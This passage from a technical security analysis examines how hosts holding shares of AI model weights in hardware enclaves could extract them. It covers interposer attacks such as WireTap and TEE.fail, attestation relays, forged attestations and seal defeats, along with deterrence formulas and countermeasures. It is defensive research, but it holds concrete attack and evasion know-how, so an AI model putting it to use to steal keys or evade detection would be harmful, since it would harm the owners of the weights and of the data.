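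### WireTap and TEE.fail

Two attacks in 2025 showed that someone with physical access could cheaply steal keys from server processors. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed one of them, WireTap, in September. It broke server SGX on machines with DDR4 memory, using an interposer that only observed the encrypted memory traffic. The researchers could learn to recognise particular values because server SGX encrypts the same value at the same address the same way each time.

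The researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the cost of the hardware at under $1,000 and reports that Intel's own verification software accepted the forged attestations. The researchers demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks that rely on enclaves.

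In *TEE.fail*, published in October, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used secondhand parts to extend the attack to DDR5 memory and TDX at a similar cost. An earlier study had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. The Intel machine they attacked was fully up to date, so a developer that insisted on the latest firmware would have accepted it.

Intel certifies a key on each Intel machine, and that key certifies an attestation key, which signs the machine's attestations. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that Intel certifies, so they could create their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX attestation on an unprotected computer.

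They also tested software that runs on NVIDIA's accelerators, which produce their own attestations. They presented an attestation from a different computer as if it were theirs, and two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation with no enclave protection. Host B could similarly decrypt its share onto ordinary accelerators while sending the developer a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer.

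The result for AMD was narrower. On AMD's newest server processors, the team took a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This is not the key that signs AMD's attestations. A host with AMD processors can obtain a false attestation in other ways, such as by using Fabricked on machines without the update.

### Why the theft can happen out of sight

A host has to restart and open the server that runs the model to read a share directly from memory with an interposer. Host B can instead buy another processor of an accepted type and steal its attestation key in a private workshop, while the server with the share keeps running unopened.

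The attestation does not reveal the difference. Flashbots, a research organisation that works on Ethereum, points out that attestations identify the code but provide no evidence of where the machine is.

Chuang and colleagues describe how an operator could profit from this on BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain that processes transactions worth millions of dollars a month. BuilderNet's users rely on TDX to hide their pending trades from its operators. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of the users "without being detected". They do not report testing whether an inspector could find signs of the key theft on the attacked machine. An inspector would have no reason to look for those signs if they didn't know the machine existed.

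### What Intel and AMD promise

Intel (2025) and AMD still treated physical attacks as out of scope after TEE.fail. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a software update, so the researchers expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

The manufacturers assume that whoever runs the data centre protects the machines from physical attack. In many applications, though, people use enclaves because they do not want to trust the operator. The proposal for model weights is one of these, since the developer distrusts the host. The manufacturers therefore do not claim to protect against the developer's main threat.

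In its reply to TEE.fail, the blockchain project Secret Network calls physical access "effectively impossible in a data center", because certified cloud providers control who can enter. This is a reasonable argument about outsiders, but SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* observes that a cloud provider's administrators, though not its customers, could plausibly have carried out an earlier attack on the same network.

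*Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that nobody with both physical access and a reason to cheat should run the machine, and suggests a neutral third party. A developer could follow this by requiring host B to rent protected machines from a cloud provider, but the developer would then have to trust that the provider was not part of the conspiracy.

### Secret Network in 2022

Secret Network runs programs on private data, such as account balances and transfers, inside SGX enclaves. Every enclave in the network stores the same 32-byte secret, the consensus seed. Anyone who has the seed can derive the keys to all the encrypted data, including past transactions, as long as the seed stays the same.

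A new machine joined by publishing an attestation on the blockchain. The existing machines checked it and sent the encrypted seed. The new enclave then saved an encrypted copy on its own disk so it could restart without another attestation.

On 9 August 2022, researchers announced a flaw in some Intel processors that could leak data from an enclave. Intel had known about the flaw since December 2021, but its attestation service still rated affected machines as fully trusted two months after the announcement. Intel planned to keep rating some platforms this way until March 2023. Van Schaik and colleagues bought a server with an affected processor, registered it on the network like any other participant and extracted the seed. They used the seed to decrypt a private transaction and a hidden image that they had placed there.

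The network's developers learned of the theft in early October from the researchers who had carried it out. As proof, the researchers signed a message with a key that they could have derived only from the seed. The developers stopped new machines from registering on 4 October.

Both sides then tried to establish whether anyone had done it before. They could use the blockchain as evidence because each registration showed what type of processor had joined. Secret Network (2022) found that fewer than 5% of the machines were of an affected type, and that only about 20 of these, including the researchers' own, had joined since the flaw became public. It could link nearly all the others to known participants, and said it was "confident that no data leakage has occurred".

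SGX.Fail, the researchers' website, concludes that "there is no way to know for certain". It divides the attack into two phases. In the first, a vulnerable machine registers with the network and receives an encrypted copy of the seed. The registration normally leaves a public record. In the second, the attacker extracts the seed from that copy without contacting the network, either immediately or years later. An honest participant with a vulnerable machine could also have completed the first phase.

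A careful thief could also have avoided the public record by using a safe machine already in the network to prepare an encrypted copy of the seed for a vulnerable one, without a registration on the blockchain. The vulnerable machine would still have needed an attestation from Intel's service, but SGX then used group signatures, which could prove that a genuine Intel chip had signed without revealing which one.

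Secret Network considered such offline attacks implausible. Its records showed which machines had joined through the normal process, but not what their owners had done with the copies on their disks. The researchers' conclusion is better supported, because those records could not have revealed the second phase.

The network moved to a new seed, which protects only later transactions. Van Schaik and colleagues advise users to assume that everything from before the change is no longer private.

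### Secret Network and WireTap

In 2025 the WireTap team repeated the theft by a different method. It used a stolen attestation key to set up a fake enclave, joined Secret Network's test network with it, and received that network's seed. The researchers told the developers that they had taken nothing from the main network.

Secret Network responded by suspending the admission of new machines and creating a list of trusted ones. It also changed the main seed in case someone else had discovered the technique first, though it called this extremely unlikely and said it had no evidence of it.

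The lack of evidence is not very informative, because a machine with a forged attestation would have registered the same way as a real one. In 2022 investigators could at least count the machines with the flawed processor. WireTap works on any server of the affected generation, so an attacker's hardware can be the same as an honest owner's.

A developer that suspects the theft of a share can also replace the shares. If the weight 42 was split into 17, 68 and 57, the developer can split it again into 30, 5 and 7. Host A's old share is useless with the other two hosts' new shares, because 17 + 5 + 7 = 29. But if all three hosts kept copies of their old shares, those still add up to 42 modulo 100. Secret Network could choose a new seed for future data, but a developer can make the old weights worthless only by training a better model.

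### A genuine attestation from the wrong machine

Host B can also deceive the developer with a relay attack, which requires no stolen key. *PRA-TLS* (2026) defines this as an attack in which a malicious program forwards an attestation request to a legitimate enclave and presents the answer as its own.

Suppose the developer delivers the file key over TLS, the encrypted protocol that web browsers use. The developer requests the attestation during the TLS handshake, when the two sides agree on encryption keys. Host B answers from an ordinary server, forwards the request to its real enclave and returns the enclave's reply. If the attestation is not firmly tied to this connection's keys, the developer accepts it and sends the file key to the ordinary server.

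The server can then pass the file key on, and the enclave starts normally and answers the developer's queries. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack, in which the attacker reads the data at the point of delivery while the legitimate service keeps behaving correctly. The developer has a genuine attestation from the right machine, exactly one key release and a working model.

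In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying an attestation to the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks, and found all seven vulnerable to relays. Some tied the attestation to a secret that the two sides share early in the handshake, but none tied it to the keys that later encrypt the data. A file key would be sent as part of that data.

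The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-33697 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. According to Sardar and colleagues, it affects Meta's private AI processing and products from Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems, among others. The researchers first informed a vendor on 7 October 2025, and the catalogue entry appeared on 26 March 2026. Between those dates, a host that knew of the flaw could have used it against a developer that had no warning.

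In *Intra-handshake.fail*, Sardar (2026) compares the attack's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 with 5.9 for Fabricked, while WireTap and TEE.fail have no catalogue entry. He stresses that a relay needs no physical access. This matters less to a host, which already has physical access to its own machines. A host would value the relay mainly because it could do everything in software, without installing a board or opening a case.

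This problem has a remedy, unlike the manufacturers' physical problem. Sardar and colleagues recommend requesting the attestation after the handshake, when the keys for the data already exist. Gu and colleagues instead have the enclave attest the temporary key it contributes to the connection, and block outgoing data until the check succeeds.

The release procedure described earlier for AMD machines also avoids the simple form of the attack, because the service encrypts the file key with the enclave's public key. A server that relays the attestation receives a file key it cannot decrypt.

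### Revoking stolen keys

Intel publishes lists of keys that it no longer vouches for, and a service that checks the current list will reject attestations signed with them. The TEE.fail researchers put a bot online that produced false attestations with a genuine Intel key, and in November 2025 Intel updated its lists so that these attestations would fail. Intel warned that a sample verification program supplied with the bot used an old, saved copy of the list and would still accept them. A developer's key service would also accept them if it did not refresh its copy.

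Intel could act because the researchers had made the false attestations public. A host that uses a stolen key once, to request its own file key, gives Intel no reason to revoke the stolen key. Even if someone discovers the theft later, revoking the key cannot retrieve the share.

A late discovery could still provide evidence. If Intel revoked a key in 2027, the developer could search its stored attestations for any that relied on that key. Host B would find it hard to explain an attestation from a chip it never declared. This works only if the attestations identify the chip and the developer keeps them for years.

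For PowerDVD, van Schaik and colleagues suggest dividing customers into small groups and giving each group different disc keys, so that a pirated film would reveal which group's keys had leaked. This depends on pirates distributing their copies, and hosts that pool their shares to use a model privately would have no reason to publish anything.

### Registering each chip

The developer can instead record the identity of every chip its hosts use and have its service reject attestations from any other chip. Chuang and colleagues propose such a list for chips in physically secure places. The WireTap researchers advise networks not to let arbitrary participants join. Phala, another of the networks they attacked, says its master key was safe because only an approved group of machines holds it.

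A list makes the secondhand processor in the workshop useless to host B, but it includes the hosts' own chips. If the service accepts any listed chip for any share, a thief who steals the key from one of those chips can request all three file keys. The thief would then need only the encrypted files, which the hosts may not guard closely.

The developer can prevent a share from going to a fake enclave by tying each share to a single chip, so that the service releases each host's file key only to that host's processor. Secret Network instead gave every machine the same seed, so one vulnerable server was enough to expose the whole network.

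| Attack | Revoking keys | Registering chips | Tying each share to one chip | Tying the attestation to the connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key stolen from an unregistered chip | Works only after discovery | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Key stolen from another host's chip | Works only after discovery | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Key stolen from the host's own chip | Works only after discovery | No effect | No effect | No effect |
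| Genuine attestation relayed from an unregistered machine | No effect | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Genuine attestation relayed from the host's own enclave | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it |

A thief with stolen attestation keys can sign an attestation containing whatever connection details the service expects, so tying the attestation to the connection does not help against stolen keys. Registration does not help against a relay from host B's own enclave, because the attestation comes from the registered chip.

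*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes also checking a proof of which organisation owns the attesting machine. This is meant to stop both relays and physical attacks, but it assumes that the owner is trustworthy and that nobody can attack the machine on the owner's premises. Here the developer already knows that host B owns the machine, so the proof would add no new information.

A host that steals the attestation key from its own registered chip passes every check in the table until someone discovers the theft. All three hosts would have to do this, or attack their own enclaves in another way, to pool the shares of a three-way additive split. Registration does force Host B to fit the interposer board to the server that runs its share rather than to another machine, but it can still do so during its planned restarts. Once it has the attestation key, it can request its file key with a false attestation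 at any later restart.

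## How likely must detection be to deter hosts?

A host that passes every check may still be exposed, for instance if Intel revokes a stolen key or an employee talks. Even a small chance of exposure could deter a host that would lose much more from being exposed than it would gain from the weights.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) turn this comparison into a formula in *NDAI Agreements*. Their model splits an inventor's secret among enclaves that belong to different providers. They assume that a break-in may leave a trail, such as damage to the processor's internal software or entries in the machine's logs.

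### The condition for deterrence

Suppose that *k* hosts together can rebuild the weights. With probability *P* someone catches them, and each pays a penalty *C*. With probability 1 − *P* nobody does, and they share the value *V* equally. Each host therefore expects to gain (1 − *P*)*V*/*k* and to lose *PC*. Collusion does not pay if the gain is no larger than the loss, which means

*V* ≤ *k* × *C* × *P*/(1 − *P*).

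The last factor is the odds of detection. At a *P* of 50% the odds are 1, so the penalties deter the theft of anything worth up to their total. At 90% the odds are 9, so the same penalties deter the theft of anything worth up to nine times their total.

The group's probability *P* depends on *p*, the chance that someone would detect a single host's break-in on its own:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^γ).

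With γ = 1, each break-in is a separate chance of discovery, and (1 − *p*)^*k* is the probability that all of them go unnoticed. Stephenson and colleagues expect conspiracies to be more conspicuous than separate break-ins, because they are more complicated and involve more people who might talk, so they set γ above 1. With γ = 2, three colluding hosts are as conspicuous as nine separate break-ins.

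| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *k* | Number of hosts that must collude | 3 |
| *p* | Probability that someone detects one host's break-in on its own | 0.5% |
| γ | How fast detection rises with the size of the group | 2 |
| *P* | Probability that someone detects the group | 4.4% |
| *C* | Penalty for each host if someone detects the group | $7.5 billion |
| *V* | Total value of the secret to the colluders | At most $1.03 billion |

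The paper misprints the probabilities in several lines, but the form given here reproduces its example, in which any three of five providers can recover the secret. The probability that nobody notices is 0.995⁹, or about 95.6%, so *P* is 4.4%. The odds are then 0.046, and three times that is 0.138, so each dollar of penalty protects about 14 cents of value. A penalty of $7.5 billion protects a secret worth up to about $1.03 billion.

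Stephenson and colleagues estimated the penalty from the market for enclave-based cloud services, which they expect to reach $15 billion a year in revenue. With a 25% profit margin and a 10% discount rate, that business is worth $37.5 billion today. They assume that a provider caught colluding loses its entire one-fifth share, worth $7.5 billion. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc".

### How the limit moves

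The result depends heavily on γ, which nobody has measured. With γ = 1 and everything else unchanged, *P* falls to 1.5% and the limit to about $0.34 billion. When *p* is small, the limit is nearly proportional to *p*, and it is zero when *p* is zero, however large the penalty. If *p* were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the limit with γ = 2 would be about $0.1 billion.

The limit also depends on how the developer splits the weights. In replicated sharing, any two of the three hosts can rebuild them. With *k* = 2 and γ = 2, the limit drops to about $0.30 billion, less than a third of the limit for three colluding hosts. The limit is lower because there are fewer colluders to punish and fewer break-ins to notice, and each thief gets a larger portion of the proceeds.

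A developer can also work backwards from the value of the secret to the detection it needs. This table keeps three colluders and a penalty of $7.5 billion each:

| Value to the colluders | Required *P* | Required *p* if γ = 1 | Required *p* if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4.3% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| $10 billion | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| $100 billion | 82% | 43% | 17% |
| $1 trillion | 98% | 72% | 35% |

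Even on the favourable assumption about γ, a secret worth $100 billion would require the developer to catch a lone break-in 17% of the time, which is 34 times the value in the example.

### What pooled weights are worth to hosts

The weights of a leading model have no market price, because developers generally sell access to the model and keep the weights. The developer's market value is a poor substitute, since it also covers staff, customers and future models. *V* is what the colluders could gain, which may be much less than the developer would lose. A host with no customers for a language model might gain little from a copy, unless it had a buyer for the copy itself.

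In the example, collusion becomes profitable once the weights are worth more than about $345 million to each of the three hosts. That value includes everything a host could earn or save with its own copy while the model stays useful.

The formula divides *V* by *k*, which assumes that the hosts split the value between them, but each host can keep a complete copy of the weights. If every host could earn the full value from its copy, the limit would be *C* × *P*/(1 − *P*), or about $0.35 billion. Competition between the hosts would reduce what each one earned, so the realistic limit is probably between $0.35 billion and $1.03 billion.

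A copy also keeps its value after the theft. In *When One Leak Pays Forever*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) study this problem for groups that jointly hold a key to encrypted blockchain transactions. If enough members sell their ability to decrypt, the buyer can read every later batch of transactions under the same key. The penalty must therefore cover the value of every period the leak exposes, with later periods discounted.

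Suppose the pooled weights are worth $1 billion a year to the hosts, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. If a better model makes the weights worthless after one year, the penalties must outweigh $1 billion. For three years of use, they must outweigh $2.71 billion (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), and for unlimited use, $10 billion. Lin and colleagues show that without discounting, no fixed penalty deters a leak that stays useful indefinitely.

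Lin and colleagues' remedy is to change the key every period so that a leak exposes only that period's transactions, but a developer cannot do the same with weights. They add that making key shares impossible to export is not enough, because a member can hand the buyer the whole device. Their scheme therefore needs devices that the system can revoke and replace once a leak becomes public.

### When a caught thief keeps the copy

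The formula also makes the favourable assumption that detection takes away the gain. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for making companies in a supply chain accountable, points out that the usual calculation treats profit and punishment as alternatives. A court could order three hosts to delete the weights, but each could keep a hidden copy or have already sold one.

If the hosts keep the gain even when caught, collusion is unprofitable only when *V* ≤ *k* × *C* × *P*. Lin and colleagues reach the same condition by calculating the penalty as the fine multiplied by the chance of tracing a leak.

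This hardly matters at low detection rates, where the limit in the example falls from $1.03 billion to $0.99 billion. It matters a great deal at high rates, because the odds of detection can grow without limit while *P* cannot exceed 1. Under the stricter condition, even with certain detection, three penalties of $7.5 billion can protect at most $22.5 billion, and protecting $100 billion would require a penalty of at least $33 billion for each host. *ECO/CPO-DAG* recommends the stricter condition as the conservative choice. The condition also suits weights better, because nobody can verify that a host has destroyed its last copy.

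### Different inputs, different answers

In *TEE-BFT*, Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou (2025) apply the same basic condition to large cloud providers and conclude that enclaves could plausibly secure about $1.19 trillion. They assume that physical access is enough to extract an enclave's secrets, so security in their model comes entirely from deterrence. Stephenson also worked on the earlier paper.

The penalty is now $135 billion for each provider, which Shamis and colleagues calculate by applying a 7.5% fall in share price, typical after a security breach, to a company worth $1.8 trillion. They set *P* at 15% and assume that colluders can take only 6% of the total value before suspicion or a security update stops them. The 6% assumption is reasonable for their main example, stolen knowledge of upcoming trades, because thieves have to keep their access for a long time to profit from it.

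The last assumption does not hold for weights, since one successful copy takes everything. Without it, the limit falls from $1.19 trillion to about $71 billion. That is still 69 times the limit in the earlier example, entirely because the penalty is 18 times as large and the odds of detection are almost 4 times as high.

Neither penalty would apply to a typical host. A company can't lose more than it's worth, so *C* is at most $100 million for a host worth $100 million. Three such hosts with the original example's *P* of 4.4% would protect about $14 million.

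Shamis and colleagues took their 15% from research on price-fixing cartels. Bryant and Eckard estimated in 1991 that a cartel had a 13% to 17% chance of getting caught in a given year. Shamis and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are uncertain because nobody can count undetected cartels. They suggest that physical traces and faulty attestations could make detection more likely for enclaves, and they call better estimates of detection rates a priority for further work.

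The comparison with cartels only partly fits. A cartel has to keep overcharging its customers, any of whom might complain, while a host can finish copying its share in a day. But the host may then use the model for years, and if that use carried a 15% annual risk of exposure, the risk over five years would be 56%. The cartel figure therefore applies better to hosts that keep using the weights than to the act of copying them.

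### Whether *p* is a fixed number

Both papers treat the chance of detection, *p*, as a property of the hardware, but it also depends on which attack the host chooses, and the host can choose one to avoid leaving evidence. Suppose that 17 out of 100 workable techniques leave a trace. A host that picked one at random would face a *p* of 17%, while a host that knew which techniques leave no trace would pick one of those and face a *p* of zero. Published attacks that leave only a normal key release in the developer's records suggest that such options exist.

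Even hosts that choose a copying technique at random may not add to one another's risk. If three hosts choose independently, the chance that at least one leaves a trace is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. If they all use the same technique, the chance stays at 17%, because either all three leave a trace or none does. With penalties of $7.5 billion, the limit is $16.8 billion if they choose independently and $4.6 billion if they use the same technique.

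The assumption that γ exceeds 1 is also questionable. Members of a larger conspiracy can protect each other, even though there are more people who could talk. *ECO/CPO-DAG* describes parties who agree not to report one another, or who coordinate their claims so that an outsider never finds two that conflict. In the proposal for weights, the other hosts are among the few who could notice that host A is behaving oddly. If they all collude, the developer loses those witnesses.

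If the group were only as likely to be detected as a single host, *P* would equal *p* and the example's limit would fall to about $113 million. The same limit applies if investigators can punish only the host whose own break-in they detected. Finding an interposer board in host A's server, for example, would not prove that host B had extracted anything.

In the formula, detection also has to mean finding evidence strong enough to impose the penalty. If the developer notices something odd in half of all cases but can prove collusion in only a fifth of those, *P* is 10%. A missing record is weak evidence of collusion if a power failure might have caused it.

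Delay also weakens the penalty. At the 10% discount rate that Stephenson and colleagues use, a $7.5 billion fine paid five years after the theft is equivalent to a $4.7 billion fine on the day the host decides whether to steal.

### Who has the most to lose

Hosts are unlikely to face equal penalties. Shamis and colleagues point out that colluders will recruit those with the least to lose, and that the recruit with the largest penalty is the hardest to persuade. If recovering the weights takes every share, the colluders cannot leave anyone out. A developer could therefore include one host with a great deal at stake.

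Suppose two hosts would lose $1 billion each and the third $20.5 billion, the same total as before. If the three must split the proceeds equally, the third refuses until the weights are worth about $2.8 billion. But the other two can offer it a larger share. Lin and colleagues allow such side payments and treat the colluders as one player, so only the total penalty matters and the limit returns to $1.03 billion.

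A state can remove a host's penalty by promising to cover its loss. If it covers one host's $7.5 billion loss, the remaining penalties protect only weights worth up to about $0.69 billion. If it covers all three hosts' losses, or owns the hosts, the penalties protect nothing unless detection is certain. A government may also value the weights for military or intelligence purposes that have no price, which makes *V* hard to estimate as well.

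The formula omits one obstacle to collusion, which is that each host needs to believe the others will join. A host that approaches its partners and is refused has exposed itself for nothing. In the model of Shamis and colleagues, staying honest is always a stable outcome if every host expects the others to stay honest, even when joint collusion would be profitable. They then assume that each host has its own slightly imprecise estimate of how profitable collusion would be. As those estimates become more precise, the hosts collude whenever joint collusion is profitable. Mutual suspicion is therefore weak protection among a few hosts who know each other's business well.

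### One flaw, several enclaves

Deterrence matters less if hosts cannot extract their shares. If three hosts use the same type of enclave, one flaw opens all three, so a 10% chance of an exploitable flaw is also a 10% chance that all three can be opened. That chance would fall to 0.1% if each enclave had a 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw and the flaws were independent.

*Pirateship* (2026), a design for tamper-proof ledgers that run on enclaves, describes enclave compromises as "inherently correlated". Machines may share hardware, an operator or a building, and a weakness in any of these can affect every machine that shares it at once.

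CoVault gives each party an enclave from a different manufacturer. Its prototype pairs Intel's TDX with AMD's SEV-SNP, and De Viti and colleagues call breaking both "a formidable challenge". They recognise that the parties' exposure to attack must not be correlated. This is a particular concern for CoVault because it places all the parties in one data centre so that their connections are fast.

*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that manages a changing group of enclaves of different types. It reports that the messaging service Signal already does something similar for its users' recovery keys, with shares in three kinds of enclave at different cloud providers. TeeDAO also refreshes the shares regularly, so an attacker who breaks one type of enclave this year and another next year cannot combine the shares taken from each.

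Refreshing the shares would help a developer whose hosts discovered their attacks at different times, because the hosts would all have to extract shares from the same period. It would not stop hosts that already had working attacks and could agree on a date to use them.

TeeDAO's security argument depends on flaws in different enclave types being uncorrelated. Past software attacks give this some support. Xu and colleagues note that Intel's SGX has had speculative-execution flaws (leaks from work a processor does in advance), while AMD's SEV has had weaknesses in its memory encryption. An attack like Fabricked, which targets the internal network of AMD processors, would not work on an Intel machine.

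Physical attacks support the assumption much less. TEE.fail extracted keys from both Intel's and AMD's enclaves, and Intel says the method covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors as well as Xeon 6. Both companies had chosen memory encryption that works at very large memory sizes, so the attack did not depend on their making the same programming mistake.

The test groups in TeeDAO show how easily one flaw can defeat a mix of enclave types. The smallest group had four machines: one with SGX, one with CSV from the chipmaker Hygon, and two with TDX. Any two shares were enough to recover the secret, so one flaw in TDX would expose it. The same flaw would expose the secret in the group of seven, where recovery took three shares and three machines used TDX. These tests measured speed, and TeeDAO's rules can limit how many machines of each type may join. A developer would also have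 to limit machines by manufacturer, since SGX and TDX both come from Intel.

### When the hardware and the operator must both fail

Eichner and colleagues make a more general argument for Google's system. They split trust between the hardware manufacturer and everyone who writes and runs the platform. Users' data stays private as long as either side does what it promised. A breach requires both an enclave failure and a dishonest operator who exploits it.

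If each safeguard had a 5% chance of failing, and the two were independent, the chance of both failing would be only 0.25%. This argument is strong when the operator is probably honest. Many enclaves have had flaws that nobody exploited because their operators had no wish to.

Once a host has decided to pool its share, its honesty no longer protects the weights and only its hardware does. The chance of a breach is then the chance that the hardware can be opened, which is 5% in this illustration. The two safeguards also do not fail independently, because a dishonest operator can cause the hardware to fail. The manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, so the operator's honesty is the developer's only safeguard against such attacks.

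Eichner and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They exclude physical attacks as very sophisticated and impossible to mitigate, and they say the first version of their system does not fully withstand a malicious data-centre operator who exploits processor flaws. They suggest adding secure multi-party computation in future. The proposal for weights already uses it, but this provides a second safeguard only if at least one host refuses to collude.

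Stephenson and colleagues recommend supplementing enclaves with "proof of cloud", which shows that a machine is in a recognised data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) assumes that the cloud provider does not tamper with its own hardware. The technique could expose a host that had moved its share to a private workshop, but not a provider that attacked the machines in its own building.

### More breaks or more evidence

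An outsider who wants all three shares has to break into three organisations and defeat three enclaves. Colluding hosts divide that work, and each opens only its own machine, in private. If the enclaves come from different manufacturers, the hosts can't share one technique. That makes the attack more expensive and less likely to succeed, but it doesn't by itself make anyone more likely to notice.

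Diversity among the enclaves strengthens deterrence considerably when some risk of detection already exists. Suppose each enclave has a 50% chance of having a flaw that its host can exploit, and the attempt carries the original *P* of 4.4% whether or not it works. If one flaw works on all three machines, the hosts succeed half the time, and the limit roughly doubles to $2 billion. If they need three independent flaws, they succeed one time in eight, and the limit rises to about $8 billion.

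If an attempt carries no risk of detection, hosts that fail lose only what they spent on it, and they can try again whenever someone discovers a new flaw. In that case, diversity delays the theft but does not deter it.

Using enclaves from different manufacturers can raise *P* indirectly. A host with an AMD processor might be able to read its share silently, while a host with TDX in its stricter mode might have to request an extra key with a false attestation. The conspiracy would then be as easy to detect as its most visible member. This works only if at least one of the enclaves cannot be attacked silently and the developer would recognise the extra request as suspicious.

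The cost of an attack adds little to deterrence. With no chance of detection, three hosts that each spend $10 million on an attack are deterred only if the weights are worth less than $30 million to them. Tripling the cost of every attack raises that limit to $90 million. With penalties of $7.5 billion, raising *p* from zero to 0.5% adds about $340 million to the limit, even if γ is only 1.

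## What would make an extraction more likely to be noticed?

Most physical evidence of an extraction is in the host's own building. An interposer board, altered boot firmware or a camera recording could incriminate host A, but host A can remove the board, restore the firmware and delete the recording before anyone asks. They count as evidence only if an outsider controls the room or inspects the machine before that happens.

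*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of tamper-protected AI accelerators, recommends enclosures that show signs of tampering for cases where inspectors can reach the hardware and nobody has to stop misuse immediately. The second condition suits model weights poorly, because nobody can take back a copy found months later. Signs of tampering can still deter a host that expects inspectors to find them.

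### Inspections and seals

Suppose host A leaves an interposer board in its server for the 181 days between the January and July restarts, and an inspector opens the server on two random days a year. The chance that at least one visit falls in that period is 1 − (184/365)², or about 75%. If host A removes the board after a week, the chance drops to about 4%, and monthly visits would raise it only to 21%.

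But host A normally has to shut the server down to take the board out, and the restart adds a key release to the developer's records. Surprise inspections are therefore useful even when the inspector finds nothing, because they give a careful host a reason to remove the board, which normally means an extra restart. The inspector also has to shut the server down to look inside, and must stay until it is running again, or the host could fit a board before restarting it.

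A seal on the case is supposed to show whether anyone opened it between visits. The vulnerability team at Los Alamos National Laboratory analysed hundreds of designs, from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, and could defeat all of them quickly with tools available to almost anyone. Across 244 designs, the median attack took 43 seconds and $5 in tools and supplies. Nearly a fifth of those designs had a role in nuclear safeguards. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added only about a quarter of a second to the attack. Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* studied 94 seals with computers and storage media in mind.

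These tests are about two decades old, and some newer seals may be better. However, a host is harder to catch than the thieves most seals are meant for, because it can buy the same seals, practise on them and work undisturbed.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals*, by the same team, proposes a seal that starts with a secret only the inspector knows and erases it when someone opens the case. The intruder would then have to put back a secret that no longer exists. An ordinary seal instead has to keep a mark of the intrusion, which the intruder can repair or hide.

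Sealing or inspecting the server does not help detect an attack that uses an attestation key stolen from a processor elsewhere. It won't reveal a software-only attack either, unless the attack altered the firmware and the altered firmware is still there.

### Enclosures around servers and accelerators

An HSM erases its keys when someone drills into it, but the share of the weights is outside its protective mesh. The proposed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) extends tamper protection to the accelerators that hold the weights. According to the standard, protecting only the component that stores the keys is not enough, because sensitive data must be unencrypted while a chip computes with it. The standard calls for detecting tampering and allows erasing data in response, but leaves the choice of mechanism to each operator.

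An enclosure could surround one chip, one circuit board, a tray of accelerators or a whole rack, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. One protected server is enough for a 56 GB share, but an 8 TB share on 44 B200s would need six, or one enclosure around all six servers and the cables between them.

Tamper sensors that rely on batteries have a weak point, because they need power even when the server is off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests a physical unclonable function, in which the device measures tiny manufacturing differences in its enclosure each time it starts and derives a key from them. If someone has drilled a hole in the enclosure, the measurements change and the device can no longer produce the key. This protects the contents without a battery, and the device can keep taking measurements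 while it runs.

The developer could make this evidence visible from outside by releasing host A's file key only when the enclosure's key has also signed the request. If host A opened the enclosure, its next request would fail, and the developer's records would show the failure. A thief with a stolen attestation key would also need the enclosure's key to get the file key. But an attack that used only software would leave the enclosure intact, so it would not cause this failure.

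*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) is part of a line of research on monitoring a whole computer with radio waves. The waves reflect off everything inside the case, so opening the lid or inserting an object changes the received signal.

None of this is available off the shelf for AI servers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says designers could adapt protection from related fields if they can make it fit accelerators and cope with the heat. Cooling is a serious constraint because a mesh that blocks every drill hole also blocks air. Repairs are also a problem because replacing a failed memory module means opening the enclosure. Someone would then have to supervise the repair, measure the enclosure again and register the new key.

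### Checks for interposers at start-up

The start-up check against BadRAM looks for two addresses that lead to the same memory. For example, the firmware could write a value to one address and check whether it also appears at another. According to Intel (2026), the firmware on its machines also locks the memory settings. If the check fails, the server cannot start an enclave, and the developer sees that the host never comes back to request its key.

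The Battering RAM board evades this check by waiting until the server is running. It then connects two address lines to ground, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight*.

A check for redirected addresses would not detect a board that only copies signals. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), the attacker places such a board in the memory socket before the server starts, and the board sends a copy of the command signals to a separate analyser. One analyser could hold a billion samples, which is less than a second of traffic at the 1,200 MHz in the paper's example. An inspector present during the attack would see both the board and the analyser.

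De Meulemeester and colleagues explain that the DDRop board deliberately creates a transmission error in a command and then suppresses the memory module's warning. The module discards the command, and the processor receives no signal that the write failed. The board does not redirect addresses or need an analyser. Even if the approved program constantly wrote test values and read them back, they would arrive normally, because the host controls when writes are dropped and needs to drop them only while the processor is preparing certain tables.

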